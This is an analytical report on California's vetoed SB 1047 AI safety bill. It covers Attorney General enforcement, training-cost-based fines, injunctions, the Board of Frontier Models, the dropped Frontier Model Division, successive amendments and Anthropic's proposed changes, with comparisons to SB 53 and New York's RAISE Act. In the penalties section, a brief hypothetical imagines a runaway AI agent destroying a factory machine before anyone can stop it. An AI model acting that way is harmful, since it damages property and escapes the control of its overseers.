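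## Enforcement by the Attorney General

When an incident report or an employee's disclosure revealed a violation, it would have been up to the Attorney General to sue. Section 22606 of the enrolled bill would have allowed a civil action for any violation, but the remedies would have depended partly on whether the violation had hurt someone or was about to.

| Remedy | Who could face it | Did it require harm? |
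| --- | --- | --- |
| Civil penalty based on training cost | Developers | Yes, or an imminent threat to public safety |
| Labor Code penalty, up to $10,000 per employee | Employers that silenced or punished whistleblowers | No further harm |
| Fixed civil penalties | Cluster operators and auditors | No |
| Injunction or declaration | Any violator | No |
| Damages, including punitive damages | Any violator | Yes, a loss to compensate |
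| The state's legal fees and costs | Any violator | No |

A court could also have granted "any other relief" it considered appropriate.

### Fines based on the cost of training

A developer that broke a safety duty would have faced a civil penalty only if the violation occurred in 2026 or later and either caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The harm could be death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft. It did not have to be a critical harm, so a single injury such as a broken arm would have been enough.

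The maximum penalty for a first violation would have been 10 percent of the market cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 percent for any later violation.

| Cost of training compute | First violation | Later violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $100 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| $309 million (Grok 4, at the prices used earlier) | $31 million | $93 million |
| $1 billion | $100 million | $300 million |

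The formula for the maximum penalty was ambiguous for a covered model made by fine-tuning another one. If a company spent $12 million on fine-tuning, 10 percent of that is $1.2 million. But the original training, which must have cost more than $100 million, also went into the model, and counting it would raise the maximum to more than $11.2 million.

The bill also did not define a "subsequent" violation. Suppose a developer skipped both the risk assessment and the safeguards before a single release, and someone died as a result. The Attorney General could have argued that these were a first and a second violation, for a combined maximum of 40 percent. The developer could have replied that a violation is subsequent only if it comes after a court has penalized an earlier one. The bill set no overall limit on a developer's penalties, so the penalties under these two readings could have differed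 by hundreds of millions of dollars.

Because any property damage could trigger the penalty, the maximum could have been far out of proportion to the harm. Suppose a developer spent $1 billion training a model and never built the required shutdown capability. If a runaway agent then destroyed a $40,000 factory machine before anyone could stop it, the maximum penalty would be $100 million, or 2,500 times the damage. A court could have chosen a much lower figure, and the federal and state constitutions prohibit excessive fines. In *People ex rel. Lockyer v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (2005), California's Supreme Court listed four considerations for judging a fine: the defendant's culpability, the relationship between the harm and the penalty, the penalties in similar laws, and the defendant's ability to pay.

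In a catastrophe, damages would have mattered much more than the penalty. The $130 billion loss estimated earlier for an attack that killed 10,000 people is more than a thousand times the maximum first penalty for a $1 billion model. The developer could also have owed punitive damages, which under California's Civil Code require clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud or malice. Malice can include a conscious disregard for other people's safety. A developer that hid failed weapons tests might have met that standard, while one that misjudged conflicting results probably would not have.

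It is less clear whose losses the Attorney General could have recovered. Until July, the bill referred to damages for "persons aggrieved", but the enrolled text mentioned only "monetary damages". That phrase could cover only the state's own losses, such as the cost of an emergency response, or victims' losses as well. The bill directed penalties to a state fund that supports the Attorney General's enforcement work, but did not specify who would receive damages.

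### Injunctions and declarations without harm

The Attorney General could have sought an injunction or a declaration before anyone was hurt. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. A declaration only settles a legal question, such as whether a developer's protocol meets the bill's requirements, and courts issue one only when there is a real dispute.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported the bill, gave two examples of injunctions in *SB 1047: What You Need to Know*. A court could have ordered a developer to fix an egregious vulnerability, or to reduce an unreasonable risk of critical harm before continuing to sell access to the model.

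Calvin explained that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so the bar would be "high but reachable". This is the usual test in private lawsuits. Before a trial, a court considers how likely the plaintiff is to win and whether waiting would hurt the plaintiff more than an injunction would hurt the defendant.

But the bar is often lower when the government sues. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a dispute over a hazardous waste site, California's Supreme Court set out the rule for laws that expressly provide for injunctions, as SB 1047 would have. If the government shows it will probably win, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this by showing that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm, and the court then weighs the actual harms on both sides.

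If a developer had refused to publish its audit report, the Attorney General could easily have proved the violation, and an order to publish the report would have placed little burden on the developer. An order blocking a $5 billion product would have been much harder to win. The developer could have shown that the order would cause it grave harm, and the Attorney General would have needed strong evidence that the model was too dangerous. The state's case would have been stronger if the developer was about to publish the model's weights, because no later order could have recalled them.

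With no Frontier Model Division to give advice, the Attorney General would have had to find experts elsewhere, possibly within days if a model was close to release.

### Smaller penalties for operators and auditors

Computing-cluster operators would have faced penalties of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, with a total cap of $10 million for related violations. The state could have imposed these penalties even if the violation caused no harm. For example, if a company rented a cluster and trained a covered model without writing a safety protocol, and the operator never checked the company's identity, the state could have fined the operator immediately. It could not have fined the company until the company's violation caused harm or an imminent danger.

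However, the operator's $50,000 fine would have been small, less than 0.04 percent of what the customer would pay for a $139 million training run.

The same provision covered auditors, but it contains a mistaken cross-reference. Read literally, it would have penalized auditors for violating paragraph (6) of the audit subdivision, which applies to developers and requires them to publish the audit report and give the Attorney General access to it. The ban on auditors knowingly making a material misrepresentation is in paragraph (7).

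A dishonest auditor probably would not have avoided a penalty because of the mistake, since the provision also penalized auditors who intentionally or recklessly violated any other part of the subdivision. A knowing misrepresentation is an intentional violation of paragraph (7). Calvin's summary confirms that the Legislature meant to penalize such misrepresentations.

In a second drafting error, the bill applied the $50,000 limit to a first violation "of Section 22604", the section on cluster operators, so an auditor's first violation was subject only to the $10 million total limit. A court would probably have applied the $50,000 limit to auditors too, since punishing a first violation more heavily than a second would make little sense.

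### Contracts and corporate structures

Section 22606 would have voided contract terms that waived liability for a violation of the bill, made that liability harder to enforce, or shifted it to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products. The section expressly covered contracts of adhesion, which are standard contracts that customers can only accept or reject.

For example, a contract term requiring every business customer to reimburse the developer for any SB 1047 penalty would have been void. A term making customers pay for harm from their own misuse could have survived, as long as it did not cover the developer's violations. The same distinction would have applied to open-weight licenses that tried to place all responsibility on whoever downloaded the model. Liability insurance would probably have remained lawful, because an insurer takes on the risk in exchange for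 a premium rather than for access to a model.

The bill also addressed what the Senate Judiciary Committee called "corporate shell games". A parent company is normally not liable for its subsidiary's debts. Suppose a parent sets up a subsidiary with $1 million in assets to train a $1 billion model on rented chips, then licenses the model from it. If the subsidiary owed a $100 million penalty, the state could collect only $1 million.

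SB 1047 would have required the court to disregard the legal separation between affiliated companies if they had "purposely and unreasonably" tried to limit or avoid liability, and if their structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties, damages or injunctive relief as a result. The companies would then have been jointly and severally liable, so the state could have collected the full amount from any of them. A subsidiary set up years earlier for tax reasons would not have met the first condition. Courts can already disregard a corporate structure in cases of abuse, but the bill would have made this mandatory when both conditions were met.

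### What individuals could do

The bill gave only the Attorney General a right to sue for violations, except that whistleblowers could seek temporary relief. Someone hurt by a model therefore could not have sued under section 22606.

Victims could still have sued a developer for negligence and used any violation of a specific duty as evidence. They might also have relied on California's unfair competition law, which lets people who have lost money or property through an unlawful business practice sue even if the law that was broken gives them no right to sue. But under the unfair competition law, private plaintiffs can get only injunctions and the return of their money or property, not damages.

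At a July 2024 hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), Wiener argued that if someone used a model to burn down a building, the victim could already sue both that person and the developer. He called this existing liability "profoundly broader" than anything in the bill. CalChamber's representative compared SB 1047 to holding an engine maker automatically liable for an unsafe car that someone else built. Wiener replied that the bill did not create strict liability, meaning liability without fault, and that car and plane manufacturers also have to follow safety procedures.

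Wiener was right about strict liability and the range of harms that tort law covers, but his comparison left out the new power the bill would have given the state to sue before any harm occurred.

### How the drafts changed the remedies

| Text (2024) | Could the state fine a developer without harm or imminent danger? | Basis of the fine | Could a court issue an injunction without them? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
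| March 20 | Yes | Cost of developing the model, excluding labor | No |
| June 20 | Yes, for violations from 2026 | Market cost of training compute | No |
| July 3 | Yes, for violations from 2026 | Same | No |
| Enrolled text | No | Same | Yes |

The March text based the maximum penalty on the cost of developing the model, excluding labor. That cost would have included data and perhaps failed experiments, so the maximum would often have been higher than one based on compute alone. It would also have depended on how the company kept its accounts, whereas compute can be priced from the size of the training run. CalChamber called the penalties "excessively harsh" in April, objecting to the percentages and to the courts' power to order a model's deletion.

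The March and June versions listed a full shutdown and deletion of the model and its weights as possible court orders. The June text barred courts from ordering deletion or imposing civil penalties for violations before 2026, and from awarding damages to injured people for violations before July 2025.

Enforcement was broadest in the California Legislature's July 3 draft. It allowed the Labor Commissioner as well as the Attorney General to sue over whistleblower violations, and it added orders to modify a model as a remedy. From 2026, violating almost any duty could have led to a fine of up to 10 percent, even if no one was hurt. The maximum penalty for failing to notify employees of their whistleblower rights could have exceeded $10 million. As written, the same formula also applied to cluster operators, although they might not have trained any model.

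In August the Legislature made harm or imminent danger a condition for fining developers and dropped it as a condition for injunctions. Calvin fairly described the change to injunctions as a simplification that brought the bill closer to existing law, but it also let the state go to court earlier.

The enrolled text no longer named shutdown or deletion as remedies, though a court could still have ordered a developer to stop operating a model. Deletion would have been harder to justify, because it is permanent and a less drastic order would usually work. In a July letter, Anthropic (2024) had suggested one such order, "full securing", under which a developer would delete all but a few copies of the weights and store the remaining copies under very strong security.

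### The dispute over enforcement before harm

Anthropic's letter also made the most detailed case against letting the state penalize developers before anything had gone wrong. It argued that AI safety was too new to have settled best practices, so the state might be wrong about what works. Anthropic's leaders had spent months writing the company's own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. The company preferred a system of deterrence in which developers would write their own safety plans and share liability for a catastrophe if an inadequate plan had materially contributed to it. Anthropic thought this would make better use of developers' knowledge and be fairer to skeptics, who could decline to guard against risks they did not believe in but would risk liability if they were wrong.

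Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made a similar argument at the July hearing. He said the bill regulated hypothetical risks with hypothetical tests, and pointed out that nobody had regulated cars in 1900. Wiener answered that huge numbers of people had died by the time car safety rules arrived in the 1960s.

Supporters of early enforcement were mainly worried about harms that no lawsuit could repair. The Senate Judiciary Committee quoted Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, who warned that waiting for concrete harms would almost certainly mean regulating too late. *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments*, a LessWrong post, described suits over inadequate safety plans as the bill's main way of preventing catastrophes. It acknowledged that the state could also use these suits to impose unjustified costs. It doubted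 that courts, which lack technical experts, would judge a plan better than the Frontier Model Division would.

A commenter on that post pointed out a more basic problem with deterrence: a developer cannot pay for damage greater than its own worth. The commenter imagined a developer worth $5 billion and a catastrophe costing $400 billion. Suppose a $50 million precaution would reduce the chance of the catastrophe by 1 in 1,000. The precaution is worth $400 million to society but only $5 million to the developer's owners, who can lose no more than the company, so they have no financial reason to buy it. Another commenter suggested compulsory insurance, which could help if insurers priced the risk accurately.

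The largest developers are now worth far more than $5 billion, so the threat of liability should be better at deterring them from causing moderate disasters. It would still fail for the worst disasters. A million deaths at $13 million each come to $13 trillion, which no company could pay. Fines after harm have the same weakness, but an injunction can prevent the harm whatever the company is worth.

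Anthropic's argument is convincing against a state agency dictating how to test a model, but much weaker against enforcing clear obligations. Anthropic accepted this. Its proposal still allowed enforcement before harm occurred if a developer failed to write, publish or implement a safety plan, made materially false statements about the plan, or posed an imminent, catastrophic risk to public safety.

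The August amendments did not follow that proposal. They kept injunctions for every duty, including those that depended on reasonable care. Anthropic (2024) called this "a vector for overreach" in a letter to Newsom. But the amendments removed fines for breaking the simplest rules. Unless the violation caused harm or imminent danger, a developer that never hired an auditor would have risked only an order to hire one and a bill for the state's legal fees. It would have had little reason to comply before the Attorney General noticed. Small fixed fines for failing to publish, report or undergo an audit would have addressed this without requiring the state to judge unsettled science.

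In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he called for clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later quoted the message.

### Penalties under SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California and New York have since adopted modest fines that can apply even when no harm has occurred. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, part of SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or does not follow its own framework. Anthropic had proposed a similar list of violations in 2024. An earlier version of SB 53 set the maximum fine at $10 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer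 Protection.

New York reduced its penalties in the same way. The RAISE Act originally allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, along with injunctions and declarations (Orrick, 2026). The New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) sets out the amended rules.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum for a first violation | 10 percent of training compute cost | $1 million | $1 million |
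| Maximum for a later violation | 30 percent | $1 million | $3 million |
| Harm or imminent danger needed for a fine | Yes, for developers | No | No |
| Injunctions in the penalty section | Yes | No | No |
| Private lawsuits under the act | Not provided for | No | Expressly ruled out |

New York can also fine a large developer $1,000 a day for operating without a current disclosure statement, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

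Under SB 1047, a developer that failed to report a stolen copy of a $1 billion model would have faced no fine if nobody was in immediate danger, and a fine of up to $100 million if the failure led to a death. SB 53 covers a theft only if someone is hurt, and after a death it would allow a fine of up to $1 million for the missing report. Only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue can face that fine, so it would be at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

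## The Board of Frontier Models and the power to change the rules

The Attorney General would have enforced SB 1047, but other officials could have changed some of its rules. Each year, the Government Operations Agency, a branch of the Governor's administration, would have written new regulations and guidance, subject to approval by the Board of Frontier Models. The board could have rejected the agency's rules, but it could not have written its own or made the agency propose a change.

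### The nine seats

The California Legislature's enrolled text divided the board's seats as follows, starting January 1, 2026:

| Seat | Appointed by |
| --- | --- |
| Member of the open-source community | Governor |
| Member of the AI industry | Governor |
| Expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Governor |
| Expert in AI safety | Governor |
| Expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure | Governor |
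| Two academics with expertise in AI | Speaker of the Assembly |
| Two members with no required background | Senate Rules Committee |

The Senate would have had to confirm the Governor's five choices. Members could not seek or take instructions from anyone, hold a job incompatible with their duties, or serve more than eight years in a row. They also could not have a financial interest in any entity "subject to regulation by the board", either when appointed or during their term.

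This last rule would have kept employees and shareholders of the leading AI developers off the board, so the industry seat would probably have gone to someone from a smaller company. The rule set no minimum investment, so under a strict reading it could have excluded a professor whose retirement fund held a few shares of Google's parent company. California's general conflict-of-interest law exempts investments under $2,000 and holdings in diversified mutual funds. The bill's restriction also ended with the member's term, so a member could have approved a rule that helped a developer and gone to work there a month later.

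Members would have served "at the pleasure" of whoever appointed them, which fits poorly with the ban on taking instructions and would have protected them less than fixed terms. The Governor would have appointed five of the nine members and also appoints the head of the Government Operations Agency. A governor who wanted a particular rule could have replaced any of the five who opposed it, though the Senate would have had to confirm the replacements.

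### Two sets of regulations and one set of guidance

The agency's work was due by January 1, 2027, and every year after that.

| Output | Binding? | What the agency had to take into account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing thresholds for initial training and for fine-tuning | Yes | The computing power behind covered models found reasonably likely to cause or materially enable critical harm; similar federal thresholds; outside views |
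| Requirements for the yearly audits | Yes | Federal, state and industry standards; outside views |
| Guidance on preventing unreasonable risks of critical harm | No, but developers had to consider it | No list |

California agencies must normally give the public at least 45 days to comment on a proposed regulation, then send it to the state's Office of Administrative Law for review. With two sets of regulations due every year, the agency would have been writing rules almost continuously.

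The guidance could have included "more specific components of, or requirements under," the developer's duties, although "requirements" is an odd word for guidance that was not binding. In its August letter to Newsom, Anthropic worried about how the guidance would interact with the binding audit rules.

If the guidance recommended ten weeks of outside testing, a developer could lawfully do six and record its reasons. But if the audit rules required auditors to compare every developer with the guidance, the four-week shortfall could appear in a published report, and the Attorney General could cite it as evidence of carelessness. The developer would have been under pressure to adopt the auditor's recommendations, though not required to.

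Anthropic thought this would probably not lead to unnecessary enforcement, and that good audit rules could give auditors well-defined standards. The bill's wording supports that view. The audit rules were meant to ensure the "integrity, independence, efficiency, and effectiveness" of audits, which would have given developers a good argument against a rule making the guidance mandatory. California law also generally bars agencies from enforcing guidelines as if they were regulations.

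### How far the agency could have moved the thresholds

In June 2024, the Assembly privacy committee proposed adjustable thresholds. Its analysis for the California Legislature described a time, perhaps five years away, when models trained with 10^27 to 10^29 operations were common. Rigorously testing every model trained with 10^26 operations might then make no sense, and the paperwork for those models could overwhelm the regulator.

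The agency could have changed only the two operation counts. It could not have replaced them with a test of capability, and only the Legislature could have changed the cost thresholds. The committee cited the fixed $100 million threshold to reassure critics, but that threshold would have made the agency's power to lower the main operation count nearly useless.

If the agency had lowered the main threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8×10^25, would have passed the computing test. But the training would have cost about $53 million at $2 an hour for an H100 and 40 percent utilization, so the bill still would not have covered the model. The table shows which training runs the lower threshold would have added at different H100 prices, with the same utilization.

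| Chip, number format and hourly price | Operations that $100 million buys | Runs added by a 10^25 threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H100, 16-bit, $2 | 7.2×10^25 | 7.2×10^25 to 10^26 |
| B200, 16-bit, $4 | 8.1×10^25 | 8.1×10^25 to 10^26 |
| B200, 8-bit, $4 | 1.6×10^26 | None |

The agency would have had more room to lower the compute threshold for fine-tuning. At $2 per H100-hour, the $10 million cost threshold corresponds to 7.2×10^24 operations, so the agency could have cut the compute threshold of 3×10^25 by about three quarters before the cost threshold became the limit. Companies that did a moderately large amount of fine-tuning would then have become developers with their own duties.

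Nothing similar limited the agency's power to raise the thresholds. If the agency had raised the main threshold to 10^27 operations, Grok 4, which was trained with an estimated 5×10^26, would no longer have been a covered model. The bill had no exception to keep models already in use covered, so the requirements for audits and incident reports and the ban on unreasonably risky use would have stopped applying to Grok 4.

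In July, Anthropic proposed letting the agency raise the threshold but not lower it. The final bill allowed both, though the cost threshold made the practical difference small.

The agency could not have raised the thresholds freely either. The thresholds would have had to reflect technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and apply to models that posed a "significant risk" of critical harm. The California Legislature's July draft used "greatest risk" instead. Under that wording, a company with a dangerous 10^26 model could have argued that 10^28 models were now the greatest risk and that the state should exempt its own model. The final wording would have covered both.

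The standards the agency had to consult could have supported different thresholds. The committee noted that the European Union used 10^25 operations for a comparable threshold. The best-known federal figure was 10^26, from President Biden's 2023 executive order, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, almost two years before the agency's first deadline.

### A missed deadline or a rejected rule

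If the agency had missed its deadline, the original thresholds would have stayed in force. The bill was less clear about what would happen if the agency adopted new thresholds on time but the board rejected them. It kept the original thresholds only if the agency "does not adopt" a regulation by the deadline, and it treated adopting a regulation and its taking effect as separate steps. Read literally, a regulation adopted in December 2026 and then rejected would have ended the original thresholds without replacing them. A court would almost certainly have kept the original thresholds in force, since otherwise the law would have covered no models.

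Empty seats could have caused a similar delay. The bill did not specify how many votes the board needed to approve a rule. If a governor who disliked the law had left the five seats empty, the other four members might not have been enough to approve one. The original thresholds would then have stayed in place indefinitely, and no binding audit rules would have taken effect.

### The Frontier Model Division

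Until August 2024, the bill would have given this work and much more to a new office, the Frontier Model Division, which the early drafts placed in the state's Department of Technology. According to the California Legislature's April analysis for the Senate Judiciary Committee, the division's main duties included reviewing developers' yearly certifications, accrediting auditors, issuing safety standards and publishing anonymized incident reports.

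The March version also had the division run confidential forums where developers could share safety practices without breaking antitrust law. Competitors can be wary of such discussions because regulators may treat coordination as collusion. By June the bill no longer included the forums.

Fees, including one that developers paid when they submitted a certification, would have funded the division. Total fees could not have exceeded the reasonable cost of its work. If the division had cost $6 million a year and six developers had split that equally, each would have paid $1 million, at most 1 percent of the cost of training a model that met the main cost threshold. The fees would have gone into a special fund, which the division could have spent only with the Legislature's approval.

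The Assembly committee's June amendments let the division change the computing thresholds. They also made its accreditation of auditors much more important, because developers would need a certificate from an accredited auditor. The committee recognized that the division could then decide who had to follow the law and how strictly. To provide accountability and a range of views, the committee put the division under a five-member Board of Frontier Models and moved it to the Government Operations Agency.

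The Governor would have appointed three of the five members, one each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia. The Speaker and the Senate Rules Committee would have appointed one each. None of the five seats required expertise in weapons, cybersecurity or AI safety, although the division's main job was to prevent disasters in these areas. The August expansion to nine seats added requirements for this expertise.

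### Why the division disappeared and what happened to its work

Anthropic asked the Legislature in July to eliminate the division. It argued that the division would have a broad, vague mandate in a fast-changing field and no firsthand experience of building frontier models. It also warned that the division might harm startups and independent developers as well as the largest companies, depending on its opinions or political agenda. Anthropic thought the state would not need such an office if it mostly avoided penalizing developers before harm occurred.

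The August amendments abolished the division. Calvin attributed this to stakeholders' worries about "excessive institutional overhead" and said the Government Operations Agency would take over the division's three most important responsibilities. The board remained, but it would have approved the work of an existing agency instead of supervising a specialist office.

| Division's work in the July draft | Under the enrolled text |
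| --- | --- |
| Update the computing thresholds | Government Operations Agency |
| Issue safety guidance | Government Operations Agency |
| Issue guidance on audits | Government Operations Agency, as binding regulations |
| Receive certifications and incident reports | Attorney General |
| Review certifications and publish a summary | No one |
| Publish anonymized incident reports | No one |
| Advise the Attorney General on possible violations | No one |
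| Prepare guidance on AI emergencies | No one |
| Appoint advisers on emergencies and open-source AI | No one |
| Propose jury instructions | No one, though the bill itself listed factors for judging reasonable care |
| Publish inflation-adjusted dollar amounts | No one |
| Charge fees | No one |

Accrediting auditors is not in the table because the July draft had already dropped it.

The change only partly answered Anthropic's objection. The Government Operations Agency had no more experience building frontier models than the division would have had, and a governor's political agenda could have influenced it just as easily. Its audit rules would have been binding, unlike the division's audit guidance in the July draft. Anthropic acknowledged in August that some of the division's powers had simply moved.

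The emergency planning was probably the most useful part cut from the bill. The division would have described which AI incidents were likely to justify a state of emergency and what the Governor could order in response. A committee would have advised the Governor on when to declare one. If thieves had stolen a model that could help make a biological weapon, officials could have started from that plan. Under the enrolled text, the Attorney General would have received the developer's report within 72 hours, but no one would have been required to plan a response in advance.

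The enrolled text also set no fees to fund the agency's new work, so the agency would have had to pay for that work, including experts, from the state's ordinary budget. This would have saved developers a small expense but made missed deadlines more likely.

### Reliance on federal guidance

The bill relied partly on the federal government for technical expertise. It required developers and computing-cluster operators to consider guidance from the US AI Safety Institute and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that housed it. It also required the state's audit rules and safety guidance to be, "at a minimum", consistent with guidance from both. This wording suggests that California could have gone further than the federal guidance as long as it did not contradict it. The bill did not require the same consistency of the threshold regulations.

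Relying on the institute made sense because a state agency would have had trouble building the same expertise, particularly on weapons, where much of the relevant information is secret. Anthropic expected the institute to use its work with AI companies to develop guidance on national security risks that California could then use.

But California could not control the institute. In June 2025, the US Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a mission more focused on American competitiveness, while keeping its work on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The new name would have caused little legal trouble, because a court could have treated the center as the institute's successor and the bill also named NIST. The change of mission could have mattered more, because if the center had issued weaker guidance that conflicted with California's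 audit rules, the agency might have had to weaken those rules to match.

### Updating the definitions in later laws

SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. Only the Legislature can make those updates, because amendments removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted. New York's amended RAISE Act is closer to SB 1047 in giving rulemaking power to a state office, which is a new one in the Department of Financial Services.

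## What each round of amendments removed

By the time SB 1047 reached the governor in September 2024, legislators had rewritten most of it in ten rounds of amendments.

| Date (2024) | Removed or narrowed | Added or widened | Prompted by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 20 | Coverage of models weak on one benchmark but similar in general ability | Protection for good-faith errors | Author |
| April 8 | The words "in 2024" in the computing test | New definition of artificial intelligence | Senate Judiciary Committee |
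| April 16 | Duty to decide whether a model was safe, now optional | Anonymous internal channel | Author |
| April 30 and May 16 | Attorney General's duty to sue, now a choice; confidential forums | State guidance on which models were covered | Author; Senate Appropriations Committee |
| June 5 | Performance test; responsibility for heavily fine-tuned copies | $100 million cost test | Author |
| June 20 | Limited duty exemption; ban on starting risky training | Auditor's certificate before use; flat ban on risky release | Assembly privacy committee |
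| July 3 | Auditor's certificate and accreditation | Yearly audit; wider whistleblower protection | Assembly Judiciary Committee |
| August 19 | Frontier Model Division; perjury; price schedule; fines without harm or danger | Reasonable care; published protocols; $10 million fine-tuning minimum | Assembly Appropriations Committee; Anthropic and others |
| August 22 | | Cyberattacks that a model conducts itself | Assembly floor |

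The entry for April 30 and May 16 lists changes in place by the second date, and some may go back to April 16. One large change concerned lawsuits by the Attorney General. The California Legislature's April 8 text required the Attorney General to sue anyone they had reasonable cause to believe was violating the law. By May 16, the bill allowed the Attorney General to sue after finding a violation but did not require it. Not every spring change loosened the bill. By early June, the penalty of perjury, which had applied to a developer's claim that its model was safe, also covered the developer's yearly certifications.

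The Senate Appropriations Committee voted 7 to 0 on May 6 to place the bill on its suspense file, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024). Costly bills wait there for a single hearing that often produces amendments, and the May 16 changes followed. LegiScan's *Bill Sponsors* (2024) lists the June 5 changes as author's amendments. In June, Wiener also committed to working with the Assembly Judiciary Committee on restructuring enforcement and expanding whistleblower protections, according to the California Legislature's analysis for the Assembly privacy committee. The July 3 amendments came partly from that commitment and changed both the enforcement and whistleblower provisions.

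The August 22 round was much smaller than the one three days earlier. Its clearest effect on developers' duties came from adding the word "conducting", which extended the definition of critical harm to cyberattacks a model carries out itself. All the changes to developers' duties that Calvin listed on August 15 are in the enrolled text, so the floor amendments reversed none of them. Calvin's list does not mention moving the first audits from 2028 to 2026, so either August round could have made that change.

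### The duty to publish uniform prices

The enrolled text skips from section 22604 to section 22606. The missing section would have regulated prices, and nothing replaced it.

Under section 22605 of the California Legislature's June 5 text, a developer that sold access to a covered model had to publish a "transparent, uniform, publicly available price schedule" for each level of quality and quantity. It also could not engage in "unlawful discrimination or noncompetitive activity" when setting prices or deciding who got access. Operators of large computing clusters had the same duties, but they could give free or discounted access to public bodies, universities and noncommercial researchers.

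In the California Legislature's April analysis for the Senate Judiciary Committee, Wiener said the section was meant to give smaller startups the same opportunities as larger players. Economic Security California Action, a co-sponsor of the bill, argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to cloud computing and large models, two of the most expensive things an AI company needs. It said the three companies also owned businesses at other stages of the industry, which gave them reasons to offer some customers better deals than others.

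A cloud company might rent H100 chips for $1.50 an hour to an AI developer it has invested in and for $2.50 to that developer's rival. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours at 40 percent utilization, so it would cost the rival about $69 million more. Section 22605 would have required the cloud company to charge both the same price. It would still have allowed bulk discounts, so the largest customers would have kept some of their advantage.

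The section had several drafting problems. The ban on "unlawful" discrimination covered only what other laws already prohibited, and the section used "noncompetitive" where antitrust law usually uses "anticompetitive". The clause on cluster operators made their prices subject to "the developer's terms of service", a phrase apparently copied from the clause on developers. The exception for universities applied only to cluster operators, so a developer that gave academics free use of its model might have broken the law.

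The exception did not cover startups either. Cloud companies often attract them with free credits, which a uniform price schedule could have ended. An injunction, the obvious remedy for unequal prices, was also available only in response to harm or an imminent danger, which overcharging rarely involves.

Anthropic asked the Legislature in July to delete the section, saying it was unrelated to preventing catastrophes and might have unintended effects on the AI and cloud markets. Calvin gave a similar reason for its removal in August, citing feedback from startups and larger companies about unintended consequences, but did not specify them. The loss of free credits would have been one such consequence. Public price lists can also make it easier for a few large sellers to match each other's prices without an explicit agreement.

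Dropping the section on published price schedules was sensible in a bill about catastrophic risk, though the schedules would have given developers and the Attorney General a common record for applying the cost test. The bill kept another measure to help smaller players, a planned public computing cluster called CalCompute, which depended on future state funding.

### Anthropic's requests and the August text

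Anthropic also requested many other changes in its July 23 letter. The table compares them with the bill's text as amended in August.

| Anthropic's request | August text | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished | Accepted |
| Delete the price rules | Deleted | Accepted |
| Remove perjury and other criminal penalties | Removed | Accepted |
| Make clear that outside testing may come before the duties that depend on it | Exception for training and reasonable evaluation | Accepted |
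| After a catastrophe, count the protocol's quality in judging reasonable care | Four factors, not limited to cases after a catastrophe | Accepted |
| Publish a redacted protocol instead of filing it, and keep a copy for five years | Published, with a copy to the Attorney General; kept until five years after the model is withdrawn | Accepted |
| Before harm, enforce only against missing or ignored protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Fines need harm or imminent danger; injunctions available for any violation | Partly accepted |
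| Let the state raise the computing threshold | The state may raise or lower it | Partly accepted |
| Expect less precise and reproducible testing procedures | Specific tests recorded before use instead of before training, still in enough detail to repeat | Partly accepted |
| Take contractors out of the whistleblower rules | No separate channels or notices, but contractors still may not silence or punish employees | Partly accepted |
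| Treat a fine-tuned model as new above $10 million or 10 percent of the original's cost, whichever is greater | More than $10 million and at least 3×10^25 operations | Partly accepted |
| Replace deletion of the weights with "full securing" | Names neither | Partly accepted |
| Delete the duties of cluster operators | Kept | Refused |
| Limit whistleblower protection to false statements about the protocol and failures to follow it | Covers any violation of section 22603, and dangerous models | Refused |
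| Exclude US military and intelligence operations from critical harm | No exclusion, though the duties yield to conflicting federal contracts | Refused |
| Delete the catch-all category of critical harm | Kept | Refused |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | 72 hours | Refused |

In August, Anthropic described the new text as halfway between its own version and the original bill. This roughly matches the table, which lists six requests accepted, six partly accepted and five refused. But the requests were not equally important. Abolishing the division changed the whole system of oversight, while the dispute over "full securing" concerned a remedy that courts would rarely have used.

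At least one requested amendment, Anthropic's fine-tuning rule, would have eased the bill for some developers and tightened it for others. It would have made another company responsible for its own version of a covered model once it had spent 10 percent of the original training cost. For a model that cost $139 million to train, the price of 10^26 operations at $2 per H100-hour, that threshold would have been $13.9 million. The August text set the threshold at 3×10^25 operations, which cost about $42 million at the same price, so Anthropic's rule would have shifted responsibility from the original developer to the second company sooner. For an original model that cost $1 billion, Anthropic's rule would have shifted it later, because 10 percent is $100 million.

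In its letter, Anthropic also overstated its case against the cluster operators' duties by saying that they duplicated "existing federal requirements". The US Commerce Department had proposed identity checks for cloud companies' foreign customers in January 2024 but had not made them final.

The reporting deadline is the clearest example of a request that was refused for SB 1047 but granted later. Anthropic asked for 15 days, which SB 53 gives developers in most cases.

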